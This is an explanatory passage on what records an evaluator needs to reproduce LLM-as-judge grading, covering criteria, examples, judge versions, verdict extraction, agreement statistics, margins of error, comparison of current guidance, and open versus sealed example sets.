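A panel wouldn't help if its members were only guessing. When each judge's correlation with the experts is near zero, the formula for a panel also gives a result near zero, however many judges it has and however closely they agree. Finding out whether a model has any skill would take a larger test, because reliably distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses takes about 190 pairs, twice as many as TASTE has.

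## What must be recorded for another evaluator to repeat the grading?

Suppose the shop corrects its judge's pass rate and announces that about 55% of its model's replies are good. An outside evaluator can check this by running the shop's judge again on the same replies, having a different judge grade them, or collecting new replies and having new experts label them. Each check tests something different and needs different records.

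### Three ways to repeat a result

Running the same judge again tests whether the shop described its procedure fully. The evaluator needs the replies, the whole prompt with any examples in their original order, the exact model and settings, and the program that turned the judge's text into verdicts. Even then, the verdicts may not match exactly. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns of this because one of its judges ran on an Amazon service that doesn't tie a model's name to a fixed revision.

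The evaluator therefore needs to know how much the judge's verdicts normally vary, which the shop can measure only by running the judge at least twice. If two of the shop's runs disagreed on 4% of replies, a new run that disagrees with them on about 4% is a successful repetition. Disagreement on 15% suggests that the model has changed or the record is incomplete.

A more modest check is to recompute the published figures from saved verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) provides files that let anyone do this on an ordinary computer, while rerunning the whole experiment requires suitable GPUs and access to the models. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) provides every reply from the judges and a script that extracts each score again from the raw text and compares it with the stored one. These checks catch errors in code or arithmetic, even after a provider has withdrawn the judge,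 but they can't show whether the judge would grade the same way again.

Grading the same replies with a different judge tests how much the verdicts depend on the grader. The new judge needs the criteria and the examples, with the reason each one passed or failed. The evaluator also needs some labelled replies to check whether the new judge is stricter than the old one and, if so, to convert its scores.

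Conversion won't always be enough. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three judges to score 200 samples on each of its metrics. On one metric, alpha between the judges was only 0.42, and their rank correlation was about as low. The judges put the samples in different orders, so no adjustment for severity could have reconciled them. Results on such a metric depend on an arbitrary choice of judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study with an analysis plan fixed in advance, found that using a judge from another provider can also change which system ranks higher.

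The third check uses new replies and new experts to test the conclusion itself. For this, the shop has to state which replies the 55% describes, how it sampled them, what counted as good and who was qualified to decide. Otherwise a different result could come from harder complaints or stricter experts. The new evaluator doesn't need the old replies or the old judge. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent.

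The claim also needs a margin of error, which people easily misread. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED describes this interval as the range of scores to expect if the test is repeated with similar questions. The interval is too narrow for that, because the repeat has its own sampling error. For two studies of the same size, the margin on the difference between them is √2 times the margin on each. The shop's 55% had a margin of about 14 points, so a second study could differ from it by up to 20 points through chance alone, and a finding that 40% of replies were good would not contradict it.

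A result can pass the first two checks but fail the third, because only new human labels would reveal a mistake that both judges share.

### The minimum record

The following record would support all three checks, provided the evaluator can also get the replies:

| What to record | Why another evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| The criteria, word for word, and the rule for passing | Rewording a criterion can change verdicts |
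| The reference examples, in order, with verdicts and reasons | They show what the criteria mean and where the pass line is |
| Who labelled the replies, each person's labels, and how they settled disputes | The labels define whose standard the judge should match |
| The judge's exact version, provider, settings and dates of use | A model's name can refer to different versions over time |
| The full prompt and the rule for reading off the verdict | The same reply from a judge can yield different scores |
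| Every verdict, by item and by criterion | Anyone can then recompute the results or calculate new ones |
| Agreement on held-out labels, with separate counts for each kind of error | It shows whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |

Recording the reason for each label keeps an evaluator from learning the wrong rule from the examples. The labels should include each expert's verdict from before any discussion, because a final verdict alone doesn't show whether the experts agreed from the start. He et al. needed each person's ratings to compare a model judge fairly with a person left out of the group.

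The record for a hosted judge should include the call date as well as the deployment name. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* lists both for every hosted judge it used, so that readers can still interpret the results after those services change. Its public release also includes the raw output of all 170,890 calls, the exact prompts and the human labels.

Another evaluator needs to know how a program extracted the verdict from the judge's output, because the method can affect the results. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a study of ways to combine judges' output, the average rank correlation was 0.26 using only the scores the judges wrote and 0.37 when the method also used scores based on token probabilities. *JudgeMoE* recommends reporting at least the range of the scale, the rule for extracting the score, and whether the score came from probabilities or from the written answer.

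The rule also has to cover replies without a usable verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined 24 papers on model judges and found that researchers almost never explained how they had handled ties, invalid replies and refusals to judge. They give an example in which a person and a judge each choose between "met", "not met" and "cannot assess" for 100 items:

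| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| **Person: not met** | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| **Person: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The record should state how "cannot assess" verdicts were counted, because the choice changes the measured agreement. If every item that either grader declined to assess is dropped, the two graders agree on 50 of the remaining 70 items (71%, kappa 0.42). Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" gives 70% agreement (kappa 0.39), and treating it as a third verdict gives 60% (kappa 0.37). The record should also include the share of items each judge declined, because dropping them hides how many there were, and a judge could raise its agreement by declining the hard ones.

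### Why a single agreement figure is not enough

Many papers report several statistics side by side, which can look like independent confirmation. Rao and Callison-Burch show that with only two possible verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and the usual form of Kendall's tau are all the same number, known as phi:

phi = (both pass × both fail − only judge passes × only person passes) / √(judge's passes × judge's fails × person's passes × person's fails)

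Kappa adds information to phi because the two are equal when the judge and the person pass equally many items, and kappa is closer to zero when they don't. Both pairs of judges from the first section had a kappa of 0.4, but phi is 0.5 for the pair that passed 80 and 50 answers and 0.4 for the pair that each passed 50. Neither statistic shows which grader is more lenient, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the four counts themselves.

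Combining criteria can mislead even more. In another of their examples, 80% of answers meet one criterion and 5% meet another. A judge could pass every answer on the first and fail every answer on the second without considering the answers. Its verdicts would be right 87.5% of the time, and kappa over all the verdicts would be 0.75, but kappa on each criterion separately would be 0. The overall figure would look excellent, but anyone with the verdicts for each criterion could discover the problem in minutes.

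The same data are needed to calculate a correct margin of error. A judge that misunderstands a reply can get several criteria wrong as a result, so ten verdicts on one reply provide less information than ten verdicts on different replies. Rao and Callison-Burch advise resampling whole items, with all their verdicts, when estimating the margin.

### What existing guidance asks for

Official guidance is still partly in draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the first draft of its guide AI 800-2 from January 30 to March 31, 2026. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of announcements for its AI centre doesn't include a final version, but it also omits the January draft, so this is only weak evidence that the guide hasn't been finalized. A newer draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),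 covers a different subject and doesn't replace AI 800-2.

NIST's January draft covers much of the technical record. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends documenting the settings, considering item-level results as well as totals, and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and ran each of their own tasks five times. The draft is less suited to judging a travel article. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft describes automated benchmarks as working best on structured tasks with checkable answers, and less well on subjective ones.

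*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), builds on NIST's draft. Like the draft, it is mainly about testing what models can do, but it does address model judges directly. It recommends that evaluators check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, keep its full logs, and record the model version, provider, settings and code version. If they revise a rubric after seeing early outputs, it recommends that they record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

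*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions, grouped into five "cards", that cover the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria and whose values they reflect, the trial phase, the final judge, and the evidence that its scores are valid. It includes questions that the other guides mostly leave out, such as whether the test set contained hard cases and what made the developers stop revising. Rao and Callison-Burch's 11-item checklist deals almost entirely with agreement statistics.

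| Part of the record | The Network | Chehbouni and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Yes | Yes, with how they were chosen and validated | Only the type of scale |
| Reference examples | Only as part of the prompt | Only as part of the prompt | No |
| Labellers and disputes | No | Partly, through questions about the test set and the team | No |
| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes, with the date | No |
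| Reading off verdicts | Yes, as part of the scoring setup | Yes | Yes, especially ties and missing verdicts |
| Detailed results | Full logs | Results that are not averaged | Counts of each kind of error |
| Agreement with human labels | Yes | One of several ways to test validity | Yes |

All three guides deal with human labels, but none requires evaluators to provide graded examples with reasons or explain how labellers settled their disputes. An evaluator could follow all three without showing others why one borderline reply passed and another failed. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their checklist assumes reliable human labels, which is doubtful for the open-ended work that model judges often grade. ISED comes a little closer to requiring the missing details by recommending that evaluators publish the rubric given to human graders and say how far people checked the judge's verdicts.

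None of the three says what to do when a judge is no longer available, though *LLJ Cards* includes a question about maintaining or retiring the system. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, ran into this risk when it tested models that recommend homes. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends a written plan for replacing the judge. Under such a plan, the shop would keep the labelled replies and the old judge's scores for them.

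### Open and sealed examples

Publishing the examples lets others check the standard. A customer group might object that the shop passes replies that contain no apology, or another evaluator might notice that two near-identical replies have opposite labels.

But developers may train later models on whatever the shop publishes, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. A model that writes replies may learn to imitate the published passes, including features that had nothing to do with their grade. A model that serves as a judge may learn the labels themselves. Its agreement with the experts on those replies will then be higher than its agreement on new replies, which is what the shop needs to measure.

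ISED recommends openness by default but makes an exception for test data. Evaluators can add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps detect whether a model has trained on the data, but this doesn't keep the data out of training. Developers can also use a released sample to generate many similar questions. ISED therefore argues that holding back a few items achieves little and that evaluators should withhold a large share.

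An evaluator can publish a lot without publishing the texts. The release for *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* has identifiers and verdicts for conversations that are already public elsewhere, and *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a planned release with identifiers, scores and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing even a comma changes the code, so anyone who later obtains the text can confirm that it is the same one. If the shop publishes the hashes of its sealed replies and labels in advance, it can also prove later that it didn't alter them to suit the result. Others can recompute the figures from such releases, but they still need the texts to run a judge again.

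The shop could publish the examples in its judge's prompt, with their reasons, and randomly split the remaining labelled replies into an open set and a sealed set. People need to see the examples because they define the standard. Others can test their own judges on the open set, and the sealed set can be used to check whether a judge has merely learned the open labels. If the split weren't random, a judge could do worse on the sealed set only because the replies there were harder.

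Suppose the shop has 200 labelled replies for this purpose, and it opens 80 and seals 120. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the open replies and 80% of the sealed ones, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is also about 10 points. The shop could only just detect a gap that large, and would probably miss a smaller one. Splitting the labels also makes the estimate of agreement less precise. At 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 5 points with the 120 sealed replies, compared with about 4 with all 200.

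Sealing also creates ongoing work, because somebody has to store the replies, run other people's judges on them and report the scores. Whenever a rented judge grades a sealed reply, the text goes to the provider, and providers differ in how long they keep data. A developer who gets a sealed score after every revision can also gradually tune a judge to the sealed set without seeing it. The shop therefore has to limit the number of attempts and occasionally replace some of the replies, which means paying experts for new labels.

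ISED suggests that impartial outside bodies keep such sets. NIST started a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in summer 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. An outside body can keep answers secret more credibly than a developer can, but it has to decide whose standard its labels follow, and others can't examine that decision unless it publishes some of its graded examples.
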